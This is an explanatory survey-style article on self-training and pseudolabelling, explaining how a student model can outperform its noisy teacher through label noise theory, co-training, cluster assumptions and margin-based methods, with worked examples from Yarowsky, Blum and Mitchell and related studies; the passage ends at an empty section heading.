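# Self-training, pseudolabelling and how a learner can outperform its labeller

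## Learning from imperfect labels: the setting and the question

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model learns from labels that an earlier version of the same model produced. It belongs to a wider group of methods in which a cheap but imperfect labeller labels many examples and a second model learns from them. These methods are useful because text, images and recordings are plentiful, while correct labels usually take a person's time and sometimes an expert's. They are also of theoretical interest because the second model is often more accurate than the labeller it learned from, even though nobody corrected the labels.

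### The two stages and the loop

In the basic procedure, a *teacher* predicts labels for many inputs whose true labels are unknown. These predictions are called *pseudolabels*. A *student* is then trained on them as though they were true. The teacher may be a model, a hand-written rule, a person, or an earlier version of the student.

Self-training repeats the two stages and makes each student the next teacher. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of these methods, set out the usual loop. It starts with a classifier trained on the few examples that carry true labels. That classifier labels the unlabelled inputs, and the procedure keeps only the pseudolabels with the highest confidence, adds those examples to the training set and fits a new classifier to the enlarged set. The rounds continue until no unlabelled inputs remain or none passes the confidence threshold.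 Each new classifier h minimises a sum of three terms:

(average loss on true labels) + γ × (average loss on pseudolabels) + λ × (penalty on the size of h)

Here the loss measures how badly h fits a label, γ sets how much the pseudolabels count, and λ sets how strongly the procedure penalizes more complex functions.

The *error rate* of a classifier is the probability that it gives the wrong label to an example drawn at random, and its accuracy is one minus that. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions available to training, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The *Bayes classifier* gives each input its most probable label. If nine in ten inputs of a certain kind belong to class A, it labels them all A and is wrong about one in ten, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on them. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label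 with the highest score. The *margin* of an example is the score of its label minus the highest score among the other labels. For a straight-line classifier, the size of the margin is proportional to the example's distance from the decision boundary, the line where the predicted label changes. Self-training commonly uses that size as its measure of confidence.

### Why a gain is puzzling

Take a task with two possible labels. Wherever the student agrees with its teacher, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree. Each disagreement either repairs an error of the teacher or spoils a correct answer. Therefore

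student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = (share of inputs repaired) − (share of inputs spoiled).

Suppose that the teacher is right on 60% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on 20%. If those disagreements fell at random, the student would correct the teacher's errors on 8% of inputs and introduce new errors on 12%, which would leave it with 56% accuracy. To reach 72%, it has to correct errors on 16% of inputs and introduce them on only 4%. It is difficult for the student to disagree mostly where the teacher is wrong, because it has no true labels to show where that is.

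Training seems to work against outperforming the teacher, since the loss rewards agreement with the teacher's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, with infinite training data, simply fitting those labels should produce perfect imitation and therefore no gain. This holds if the student's hypothesis class contains the teacher's function or one indistinguishable from it. Self-training always meets this condition because the student and teacher are the same kind of model. The classifier's existing function already fits the labels it produced, so Amini and colleagues warn that pseudolabelling everything at once and retraining will leave its performance unchanged.

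The second stage also adds no new information about the true labels, because the pseudolabels come only from the teacher and the inputs. Two sources of improvement remain. The first is the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, including which inputs lie close together and which features occur together. The second is the student's tendency to learn some functions rather than others, which depends on its design, its training and, for a pretrained model, what it learned beforehand. Each source helps only if it is related to the true labels. According to the theoretical work that Amini and colleagues survey, unlabelled data improve a classifier only when the distribution of inputs is related to the function to be learned. If labels were assigned to inputs at random, for example, more unlabelled inputs would not help.

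### Three things to beat

A claim that a student "outperforms" is incomplete without a comparison, and writers on the subject use three. The student may beat its teacher. It may beat a model trained only on the available true labels, in which case the unlabelled data helped. Or it may match a student of the same kind trained entirely on true labels, which serves as a ceiling.

In the first round of self-training, the teacher is the model trained on the few true labels, so comparing the student with its teacher is the same as comparing it with training on the true labels alone. With an outside teacher, the two comparisons can give different results. A large network trained on labels from a crude keyword rule could outperform the rule and still do worse than it would have done with fifty hand-labelled examples.

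Burns and colleagues put teacher, student and ceiling into one number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

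PGR does not show the size of the gain. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on science questions, separately on the labels of two teachers. The weaker teacher was right 64.7% of the time and its student 77.9%; the stronger teacher was right 83.8% of the time and its student 88.1%. With a ceiling of 93.4% for both, PGR was 0.46 and 0.45, although the first student gained 13 points over its teacher and the second gained four. On yes-or-no reading questions, the weaker teacher's student improved on its teacher by one point. When a variant of the training reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, the student scored below the teacher, giving a PGR of −0.11. PGR also becomes unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If they are two points apart, one point of noise in the student's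 score changes PGR by 0.5.

### From 1965 to 2023

Early researchers mostly studied the limit on how well a learner could perform with imperfect labels. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that must detect a fixed but unknown pattern occurring at random. When somebody tells the machine each time whether the pattern was present, it converges to the matched filter, the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the true answers with the machine's own output. This version never converges to the matched filter, but Scudder found that "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

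Thirty years later, Yarowsky's experiment on word meanings, described below, brought the loop to natural language. The method succeeded before there was a formal account of it. Whitney and Sarkar (2012), in *Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation*, noted that some variants of the algorithm provably optimise a stated objective, but thought it unclear whether any performed as well as the original.

In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) applied the idea to deep neural networks and compared the results with training on the few true labels alone. At every update, the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image served as that image's label. The pseudolabels had no weight early in training and steadily more later, because too large a weight disturbs the fit even to the labelled images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 labelled images had an error rate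 of 21.89%. Pseudolabels reduced it to 16.15%, and adding a preliminary stage of training on images without labels reduced it further to 10.49%. With 3,000 labelled images, the gain from pseudolabels was much smaller, from 3.72% to 2.80%. Lee also used 1,000 further labelled digits to choose the settings, so the result for 100 labels depended on more than 100 true labels.

Lee's method seems to contradict the warning that pseudolabelling everything at once changes nothing. It could still change the network because the labels differed from the network's exact outputs. An output of 0.7 for the digit 3 became a label of 1, so the loss was above zero and each update pushed the network towards more confident predictions. Whether more confident predictions are also more accurate depends on how the inputs are distributed.

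In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI revived the question by training large pretrained language models on labels from much smaller ones. Earlier work had mostly used students no more capable than their teachers. In these experiments the student was far more capable, and it outperformed its teacher in nearly every setting, an effect the researchers named *weak-to-strong generalization*.

### Yarowsky's experiment

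*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) presents a method for deciding which of two meanings a word has each time it occurs, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. The method relies on two regularities of language. The first, "one sense per collocation", is that a given word in a given position near the ambiguous word nearly always goes with the same meaning. This holds more than 97% of the time for content words immediately next to the ambiguous word. The second, "one sense per discourse", is that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document. In 37,232 hand-tagged examples, words that recurred in a document took the document's majority meaning 99.8% of the time, but only about half of the occurrences had another in the same document.

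The worked example begins with 7,538 untagged occurrences of "plant". Yarowsky picked two seed words, "life" for the living sense and "manufacturing" for the factory sense, and tagged every occurrence that had one of them nearby. This crude rule, the first teacher, tagged 82 occurrences as living things and 106 as factories, and left the other 7,350 (about 98%) untagged.

The student is a decision list, an ordered list of clues in which the highest clue that applies to a sentence settles the answer and all the rest count for nothing. Training gives each clue the score

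log [ Pr(living | clue) / Pr(factory | clue) ]

and ranks the clues by how far the score lies from zero, in either direction. After training on the 188 seed examples, the seeds themselves head the list, with "plant life" at 8.10 and "manufacturing plant" at 7.58. But the list also holds clues that nobody supplied. The word "animal" nearby indicates a living plant (6.27), and "equipment" (4.70) and "employee" (4.39) indicate a factory. They are on the list because they happened to occur near "plant" in some of the seed examples.

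The new list then tags the whole collection, and every occurrence whose tag is probable enough joins the training set for the next round. A sentence that contains "animal" but not "life" now has a label, so its other words can become clues. The discourse rule adds more labels and can correct wrong ones. In one document, the list had tagged two occurrences as "living", and the rule gave the same tag to a third, in a sentence about bacterial and plant cells. That made "cell" available as a clue even if it had never appeared near an earlier clue. In another document, three "living" tags overrode a mistaken "factory" tag. The loop stops when the set of untagged occurrences no longer changes. By then, "plant growth", "car" and "plant height" have replaced the seeds at the top of the list.

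Early mistakes need not last. An occurrence stays in the training set only while the probability of its tag stays above the threshold, so it returns to the untagged pool if later examples weaken the evidence for the clue that put it there. Some wrong clues still become entrenched, and Yarowsky widened the window of surrounding words after the loop had converged, and randomly varied the threshold, to dislodge them.

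The test covered twelve words, with an average of 3,936 occurrences each, from a corpus of 460 million words.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the commoner meaning | 63.9% |
| One seed word for each meaning | 90.6% |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
| Seeds from frequent neighbouring words, sorted by a person | 95.5% |
| Dictionary seeds, discourse rule once at the end | 96.1% |
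| Dictionary seeds, discourse rule in every round | 96.5% |
| Same decision list trained on true labels, no discourse rule | 96.1% |

The best self-trained list scored slightly higher than the list trained on true labels, but it used the discourse rule and the supervised list did not. Without that rule, the self-trained lists scored below the supervised list by 5.5 points with one seed word for each meaning, 1.3 points with dictionary seeds and 0.6 points with seeds sorted by a person. The averages also include one outright failure. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or a drink, one seed word for each meaning gave 59.6%, while always choosing the more common meaning would give 82.8%. Dictionary seeds raised the result to 95.8%. Yarowsky remarks that using one seed word for each meaning works worst when a meaning is too complex for one word to represent.

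The loop used no true labels after the seeds were chosen, so the improvement came from the untagged text. Most occurrences of "plant" have several clues around them, so a clue already on the list can label an occurrence, and another clue from that occurrence can then join the next list. When a label is wrong, the remaining clues tend to contradict it. The student could exploit this redundancy only because it was designed to treat nearby words and other occurrences in the same document as the relevant evidence.

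Several different mechanisms can make a student disagree with its teacher mainly where the teacher is wrong. The teacher's errors may be independent of the student's input features, so that they average out. Co-training, in which two learners use different parts of each example and label data for each other, relies on this. The inputs may form clusters, and a boundary that moves into the gap between two clusters corrects labels on both sides. Correctly labelled examples may surround the mislabelled ones closely enough that a student which gives nearby inputs the same label will correct the mistakes. The errors may be too irregular for the student to represent, or to learn in the available training time. Finally, selection or voting among the pseudolabels can remove some of the errors before the student trains.

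## When the teacher's errors are independent of what the student sees

Random errors are the easiest kind for a student to overcome. Suppose a clerk sorts photographs of cats and dogs and presses the wrong key three times in ten, whatever the photograph shows. In any large group of similar photographs, about 70% will have the right label, so a student that learns the most common label for the whole group learns the right one.

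### Labels that flip at random

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) made this argument exact for tasks with two labels. In its model, every example has the same probability η of being labelled wrongly, and each error is independent of the others. The error rate η is below 1/2, the point at which the labels would carry no information.

Let d be the student's true error rate. The student disagrees with a label if the student is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or if the student is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives

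disagreement with the labels = η + (1 − 2η)d

Because 1 − 2η is positive, disagreement with the labels rises with the true error, so the student that disagrees least also makes the fewest errors. If the teacher is right 70% of the time (η = 0.3), a perfect student disagrees only with the 30% of labels that are wrong, while a student with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 34% of the labels.

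The cost is in data. Without noise, ten percentage points separate those two students, and with noise only four do. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, give Angluin and Laird's guarantee in a compact form. A student that picks the least-disagreeing of N functions, one of which is correct, has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

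[2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)] × ln(2N/δ)

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is 6.25 at η = 0.3 and 100 at η = 0.45. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite hypothesis classes, with the same inverse-square dependence on the distance between η and 1/2.

The student does not need to know η, because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate that any function achieves. But finding that function can be hard. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large problems, even when each candidate rule only requires certain features to be present. The guarantee also depends on the errors being random. If an adversary chooses and labels some share of the examples, for a very wide range of hypothesis classes no learner can guarantee an error rate as low as that share.

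### Two views of one example

Most teachers' errors are not random. A keyword rule or a trained model computes its label from the input, so it makes the same mistake each time it meets the same input. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes a setting in which such mistakes still behave like random ones, because the teacher uses one part of each example and the student uses another. In the paper's example, one *view* of a web page is the words on it, and the other is the words in links that point to it from other pages. Co-training trains one classifier on each view.

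Their theorem assumes that each view is enough to determine the true label, and that the views are independent of each other given that label. Among course home pages, for instance, the words on a page must not help predict the words in the links.

The teacher only has to be a *weakly-useful predictor*, a rule that fires on a non-negligible share of examples, among which the positive label is noticeably more common than it is overall. For example, a rule that fires whenever "handouts" appears on a page might serve as a weakly-useful predictor of course home pages. A student can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples alone if it has such a rule on the first view and its hypothesis class on the second view is learnable under random label noise.

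The proof treats the rule's output as a noisy label for the second view. Let p be the share of examples that are truly positive, c the share on which the rule fires, and q the share of those firings that are correct. The rule then misses a share α of the true positives and fires on a share β of the true negatives:

α = 1 − qc/p

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

Conditional independence enters here. Among true positives, whether the rule fires has nothing to do with the second view, so from the student's side every positive example has the same probability α of carrying a wrong label. Likewise, every negative example has probability β. This is *class-dependent* noise, in which the error rate varies with the true label and with nothing else that the student can see. Adding the two rates gives

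α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

A weakly-useful predictor has c above zero and q above p, so the rates always sum to less than 1. Blum and Mitchell then show that this is enough, even if one of the rates is far above one half.

Suppose that half of all pages are course pages, and that the rule fires on 20% of pages and is right on 80% of those. Then α = 0.68, β = 0.08 and their sum is 0.76, so learning should succeed. But minimising disagreement with the labels would fail. Because 68% of course pages carry a negative label, a student that classifies every page as negative disagrees with only 20% of the labels, while a perfect student disagrees with 38%.

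Blum and Mitchell fix this by adding more noise. If the student's trainer changes a random 37.5% of the negative labels to positive, the error rate becomes 42.5% in both classes. That is ordinary random noise with η below one half, so the perfect student now has the lowest disagreement rate. If α and β are unknown, the procedure tries every possible number of flipped labels and tests the resulting classifiers on separate data.

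Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, explain why such a correction works. If most labels are correct, in the sense that α + β is below 1, class-dependent noise moves the cutoff but doesn't change how inputs rank by their probability of being positive. In the example, a student that estimates the probability of a positive label would give every course page 0.32 and every other page 0.08. Any cutoff between those values sorts the pages perfectly, while the usual cutoff of 0.5 labels them all negative. Blanchard and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise rates from the noisy data, provided that neither class's distribution is partly made up of the other's. Their practical case was a detector that has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, where a pure sample of either is hard to collect even in a laboratory.

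### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 hand-labelled pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. In each of five runs, they set aside 263 pages for testing and kept the true labels of only 12 others, three positive and nine negative. The rest served as unlabelled data.

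They trained one classifier on the words of the page and another on the words of the links. Both used naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from individual words as if they were independent given the class. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier scored a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and added its most confident positive and its three most confident negatives, with those labels, to a shared training set. A third, combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the other two.

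| Error rate on test pages | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 true labels only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training more than halved the errors of the page-based and combined classifiers but barely helped the link-based one. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express the distinction well. If so, the link view would not meet the theorem's assumption that it determines the label.

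The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task on one collection, and the experiment tests a different procedure from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, a fixed rule labels examples once, and a noise-tolerant learner then trains on those labels. In the experiment, two classifiers exchange confident labels over many rounds, and each also trains on its own labels. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, saw no apparent relationship between the theorem and the iterative algorithm.

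### Agreement as a measure of accuracy

Dasgupta and colleagues gave a guarantee that applies to any pair of classifiers, however they were trained, and uses quantities measurable on unlabelled data. It again assumes that the views are independent given the label. Under that assumption, two classifiers that use different views make their mistakes independently within each class. If there are two classes and each classifier is wrong on 10% of the examples in each class, the classifiers will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of examples. Two classifiers that rarely disagree, and that do not give every example the same label, must therefore rarely be wrong.

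The classifiers may abstain, as Yarowsky's decision list did when no clue was strong enough. Take the unlabelled examples to which the second classifier gives label i and on which the first does not abstain. Let A be the share of these on which the first also gives label i, D the share on which it gives another label, and s an allowance for sampling error. Then, with high probability,

first classifier's error rate on class i ≤ (D + s) / (A − D − 2s)

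This holds when the denominator is positive for every class, and the error rate counts only examples on which the first classifier does not abstain. If the two classifiers agree 95% of the time and s is 0.01, the bound is 0.06/0.88, or about 7%. If they agree only 60% of the time, the bound is above 100% and gives no information. The allowance s grows with the complexity of the classifiers and shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, so with enough unlabelled data the guarantee can be strong even for a complex classifier.

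Two classifiers that both swap "course page" and "other page" agree as often as two correct ones, so a few true labels are needed to determine which class is which. More seriously, the guarantee no longer holds if the classifiers make the same mistakes. If a department puts the word "course" both on its seminar pages and in the links to them, both classifiers may mislabel those pages and still agree.

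### How plausible is independence?

Blum and Mitchell had doubts about their own assumption that the two views are independent within each class. They first call it somewhat plausible, since a page and a link to it usually have different authors, but they observe in a footnote that their theorem makes it look less plausible. If the assumption held, only four pairs of classifiers would agree on every example: the correct pair, the same pair with the labels reversed, and the two pairs that give every example the same label. The unlabelled pages alone would then almost determine the true labels, which is a lot to expect of real data.

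A variation on the earlier example shows the harm done when the rule's errors depend on what the student sees. Suppose that half of the course pages are for physics and half for history, and that the rule fires on 60% of the physics pages but only 4% of the history pages. It still fires on 32% of course pages overall and 8% of other pages, so α + β is still 0.76. But links usually mention the subject, so the student can tell physics from history. History course pages get positive labels less often than non-course pages, so a student with a cutoff between 0.08 and 0.32 rejects all the history pages. Its accuracy is 75%, which is better than the rule's 62%, but more data will not improve it.

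For errors that depend on the input, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 at every input, not just on average. For the history courses in the example, they sum to 1.04.

Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, consider conditional independence too strong for real applications and describe two weaker substitutes. Abney showed in 2002 that co-training can tolerate limited dependence between the views. Balcan and colleagues later replaced independence with *expansion*, which roughly requires every small set of same-class examples to be linked to others outside it.

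Wang and Zhou (2017) prove that two classifiers can improve each other even when they share the same view, if they disagree enough at the start, for example because they use different learning algorithms. Some of their disagreements must then be cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. As the two exchange labels, their error rates fall and then level off.

### When teacher and student see the same input

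In ordinary self-training, the student uses the same features as its teacher, so the teacher's mistakes are a fixed function of the student's input. A co-training teacher's mistakes are also a fixed function of the features it uses, but the student doesn't have those features, so the mistakes look random given the student's input.

Angluin and Laird gave a small example of how minimising disagreement with the labels can fail when the error rate depends on the input. The only two inputs, a and b, are both truly positive. Input a makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct classifier disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A classifier that marks input a as negative and b as positive disagrees with only 47.2%, so minimising disagreement selects it, even though fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall.

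Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this into a general theory. For two labels, let r(x) be the probability that the true label of input x is positive and r′(x) the probability that the label in the training data is positive. They define the *relative signal strength* at x as

(r′(x) − 1/2) / (r(x) − 1/2), or 0 if this ratio is negative

If the true label is certain and 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the strength is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which matches the earlier factor 1 − 2η. The strength is zero wherever the wrong label is more common.

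Suppose the signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a student ignores the noise and minimises disagreement, its expected error rate exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most ε plus a term proportional to 1/κ that vanishes as the data grow. No other learner can do much better in the worst case. With two classes, an excess error of at least ε/2 is unavoidable without further assumptions.

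If a trained teacher always gives the same label to the same input, and the input determines the true label, then the signal strength is 1 where the teacher is right and 0 where it is wrong. ε is therefore the teacher's error rate, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than a copy of the teacher. Both this result and the remark by Burns and colleagues about perfect imitation assume that the student's hypothesis class contains the function that best fits the labels.

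### Deep networks trained on wrong labels

The theory also predicts that a student can tolerate very noisy labels if the true label remains the most common one at each input. With ten classes, 89% of the labels can be wrong if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, because the correct label still has 11% and each wrong label has less than 10%.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested deep networks close to this limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added many more with random labels. On the MNIST digits, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40% under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels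 for every correct one.

The data requirement also grew roughly as the theory suggests. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. The excess of correct labels over chance fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so an inverse-square law would predict a factor of 21.5.

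In another experiment with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. The network did almost as well as it had with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. In all of these experiments, however, the noise could depend on an image's class but not on the image itself.

Trained models, however, make labelling errors that depend on the example. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared ten separate rounds of class-dependent noise with ten of noise based on a large language model's labelling. The class-dependent noise spread wrong labels evenly over the examples of a class, while the model-based noise repeatedly put them on the same examples. Collecting more labels from such a teacher does little to average out its errors.

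Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, measured the effect on students. One of their data sets consists of CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by a model picked at random from a pool of imperfect models. They trained networks on these labels in the ordinary way and tested the networks against true labels.

| Correct training labels | Student's accuracy |
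|---|---|
| 89.2% | 84.4% |
| 80.6% | 79.1% |
| 52.2% | 63.3% |

The student was more accurate than its labels only at the highest noise rate. At the two lower rates, part of the shortfall may be due to the network itself, which would make some errors even if trained on true labels. Still, the contrast with random noise is large. In Rolnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network reached 85% accuracy although only about 18% of the labels were correct, including those right by chance. The comparison is rough, because the networks differed and Rolnick and colleagues supplied eleven labels for every original image.

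Islam and colleagues also produced errors by degrading images before trained models labelled them. These errors were concentrated in particular classes. Heavy pixel noise often led the models to answer "frog", and blur often led them to answer "cat". At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on labels from imperfect models given clean images. At higher rates, the structure of the errors mattered more, and methods designed for noisy labels failed in ways that they had not with the imperfect models' errors.

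Human labels can contain many mistakes and still train an accurate classifier. Zhu and colleagues used the worst set of labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators. In that set, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they estimated that a wrong label was more probable than the correct one for at most about 4% of the images. A linear classifier trained on those labels without any correction reached 95.7% accuracy, about 36 points above the labels themselves. Its inputs were features from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled images. When they instead trained all the layers of a 50-layer network on noisy labels, it overfitted, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased.

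## Clusters, margins and what unlabelled data can say about labels

The linear classifier that beat its noisy labels by 36 points used features that DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled images. Such features tend to place images of the same class close together, so a mislabelled image usually sits among correctly labelled ones. Unlabelled inputs can therefore provide part of the information missing from a poor teacher's labels.

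### Why inputs alone are not enough

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs, or how common each input x is, and let p(y|x) be the probability of label y given that input. Unlabelled data give information about p(x), while a classifier needs p(y|x). Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory of *semi-supervised learning*, which combines a few true labels with many unlabelled inputs. They recount an argument by Seeger from 2000. Suppose p(x) and p(y|x) are drawn independently. Unlabelled inputs are then evidence about p(x) only, so a Bayesian learner that has seen 50 labelled examples will have the same beliefs about p(y|x) after a million unlabelled inputs as before.

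The survey also covers a similar result by Golovnev and colleagues that does not use probabilities over rules. If there are finitely many inputs and any assignment of labels to them is possible, the labels seen so far do not constrain the rest, and knowing exactly how common each input is does not help to guess the remaining labels. At the other extreme, Göpfert and colleagues constructed a case in which p(x) determines the Bayes classifier, so a learner that knows p(x) needs no labels.

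Seeger's argument has one exception. A classifier's error rate is an average over inputs, so it depends on p(x) even when p(y|x) does not. If no function in the hypothesis class fits every input, the student must make some errors, and unlabelled inputs show which regions are rare enough that errors there add little to the average. Sokolovska and colleagues proved that reweighting the labelled examples to match the true frequencies of the inputs can help for this reason, although with plentiful labels it helps only if the model is misspecified.

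### Three assumptions that link inputs to labels

*Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) sets out the usual assumptions. The *cluster assumption* is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, though a class may consist of several clusters. *Low-density separation* assumes that the decision boundary lies where inputs are rare. The two assumptions are equivalent, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. For instance, an image halfway between a handwritten 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

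To make the cluster assumption exact, Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, fixes a density λ and considers the set

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

The set Γ(λ) may have several connected pieces, called clusters. The assumption is that the Bayes classifier gives all inputs in a cluster the same label. Lowering λ makes this assumption stronger, because the clusters grow and may merge. Inputs outside Γ(λ) can have any labels.

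A boundary through a sparse region also leaves few examples with small margins, because the share of inputs within a small distance r of a boundary is roughly 2r times the density integrated along it. If the boundary runs down the middle of an empty gap of width 2r, every example is at least r away from it.

The *manifold assumption* is that inputs lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of a turning cup, for example, have thousands of pixels but trace out a single loop as the angle changes. Mey and Loog note that writers use the term in two senses. Some mean only that such a surface exists, and others add that labels change slowly along it. Lafferty and Wasserman showed in 2007 that, for predicting smooth numerical quantities, knowing the surface alone does not speed up learning, because a learner using only labelled data can adapt to it. Also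 assuming that labels change slowly along the surface does speed up learning.

An example by Niyogi shows how large the benefit can be. The inputs lie on a closed curve of unknown shape in the plane, with one half of the curve labelled positive and the other negative. A learner that knows the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes. If it doesn't know the curve, no finite number of labels guarantees a good classifier, because almost any pattern of labels on the points seen so far is consistent with some curve.

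### How training moves the boundary into a gap

Retraining a model on its own pseudolabels changes nothing if the loss only counts wrong labels. Chapelle and colleagues note that a method that maximises margins, however, pushes the decision boundary away from the unlabelled points.

The *support vector machine* is such a method. It computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, predicts the sign of the score, and penalizes any labelled example whose score is not at least 1 on the correct side. The distance from the boundary to the points with a score of 1 is 1/‖w‖, so keeping ‖w‖ small keeps the margin wide. In the *transductive* version, which goes back to Vapnik, the machine also chooses labels for the unlabelled inputs so that the margin is as wide as possible. With true labels y = ±1, it minimises

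½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)) + C* × Σ max(0, 1 − |f(x)|)

where the first sum runs over labelled examples and the second over unlabelled ones. The absolute value appears because the cheapest label for an unlabelled input is always the one that the classifier already predicts.

Finding the best solution is hard because even 50 unlabelled inputs have more than 10¹⁵ possible labellings. In the book by Chapelle and colleagues, Joachims describes an algorithm that is a form of self-training. It labels all the unlabelled inputs in every round and slowly raises their weight C*, much as Lee's method for neural networks later did.

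Grandvalet and Bengio's *entropy minimisation* applies the same idea to classifiers that output probabilities. If p is the predicted probability of the positive label, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is zero when the prediction is certain and highest, at 0.69, when both classes are equally likely. Training adds the average entropy on unlabelled inputs to the ordinary loss. Because a smooth classifier is uncertain only near its boundary, the average is low when few inputs lie near the boundary.

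Hard pseudolabels have much the same effect because they also push predictions towards certainty. If f is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), the loss on a pseudolabel is ln(1 + e^(−|f|)). All three penalties on an unlabelled input are therefore largest at the boundary and shrink as the input moves away from it.

| Size of score, and the probability it implies | Transductive machine | Entropy | Hard pseudolabel |
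|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 (73%) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 3 (95%) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with 30 just to the right of the boundary and 10 just to the left, at similar distances. The 30 have positive pseudolabels, so moving the boundary left, away from them, lowers their loss, while the 10 have negative pseudolabels, and moving it right lowers theirs. Because the group on the right is larger, moving left lowers the total loss. The boundary therefore moves left, into the sparser region, until the two groups' effects on the loss balance.

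Training can also reduce these penalties in ways that do not help. Multiplying every score by ten makes all predictions more confident without moving the boundary, which is one reason to penalize large weights. Moving the boundary past all the data gives every input a large margin and the same label, so practical methods usually keep the share of positive labels close to that in the labelled examples. The boundary also settles in a gap near its starting point, which may not be the gap between the classes. If two Gaussian clusters overlap, there may be no gap, and the outcome depends on the initial classifier and the details of the loss.

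### Naming the clusters

Once a student knows the clusters, it needs labels only to name them. Suppose that all the members of a cluster share one true label, and that a teacher labels 11 of them, each correctly with probability 0.7 and independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six labels are, which has probability

Σ (11 choose k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to 11, or about 0.92

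The student then gives the majority label to the whole cluster, including the members that the teacher mislabelled and those it never saw. The probability that this label is correct is 84% with five labels and 98% with 25. Because every point in the cluster gets the same label, 11 labels give a 92% chance that all the points are right and an 8% chance that all are wrong.

Independence matters here only because the teacher labels a small sample. If it labels the whole cluster and gets 70% right, the correct label wins the vote even if a fixed rule produced all the mistakes. Voting within a cluster can correct some systematic errors that would remain however many labels were averaged at a single input.

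The vote can also lower accuracy. Suppose two clusters are equally large and the teacher is right on 90% of one and 40% of the other. The teacher's accuracy is 65%, but the student gets the first cluster entirely right and the second entirely wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. The teacher therefore has to be right more than half the time in each cluster, or at least in clusters that hold most of the data, and not just overall.

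### How many labels clusters save

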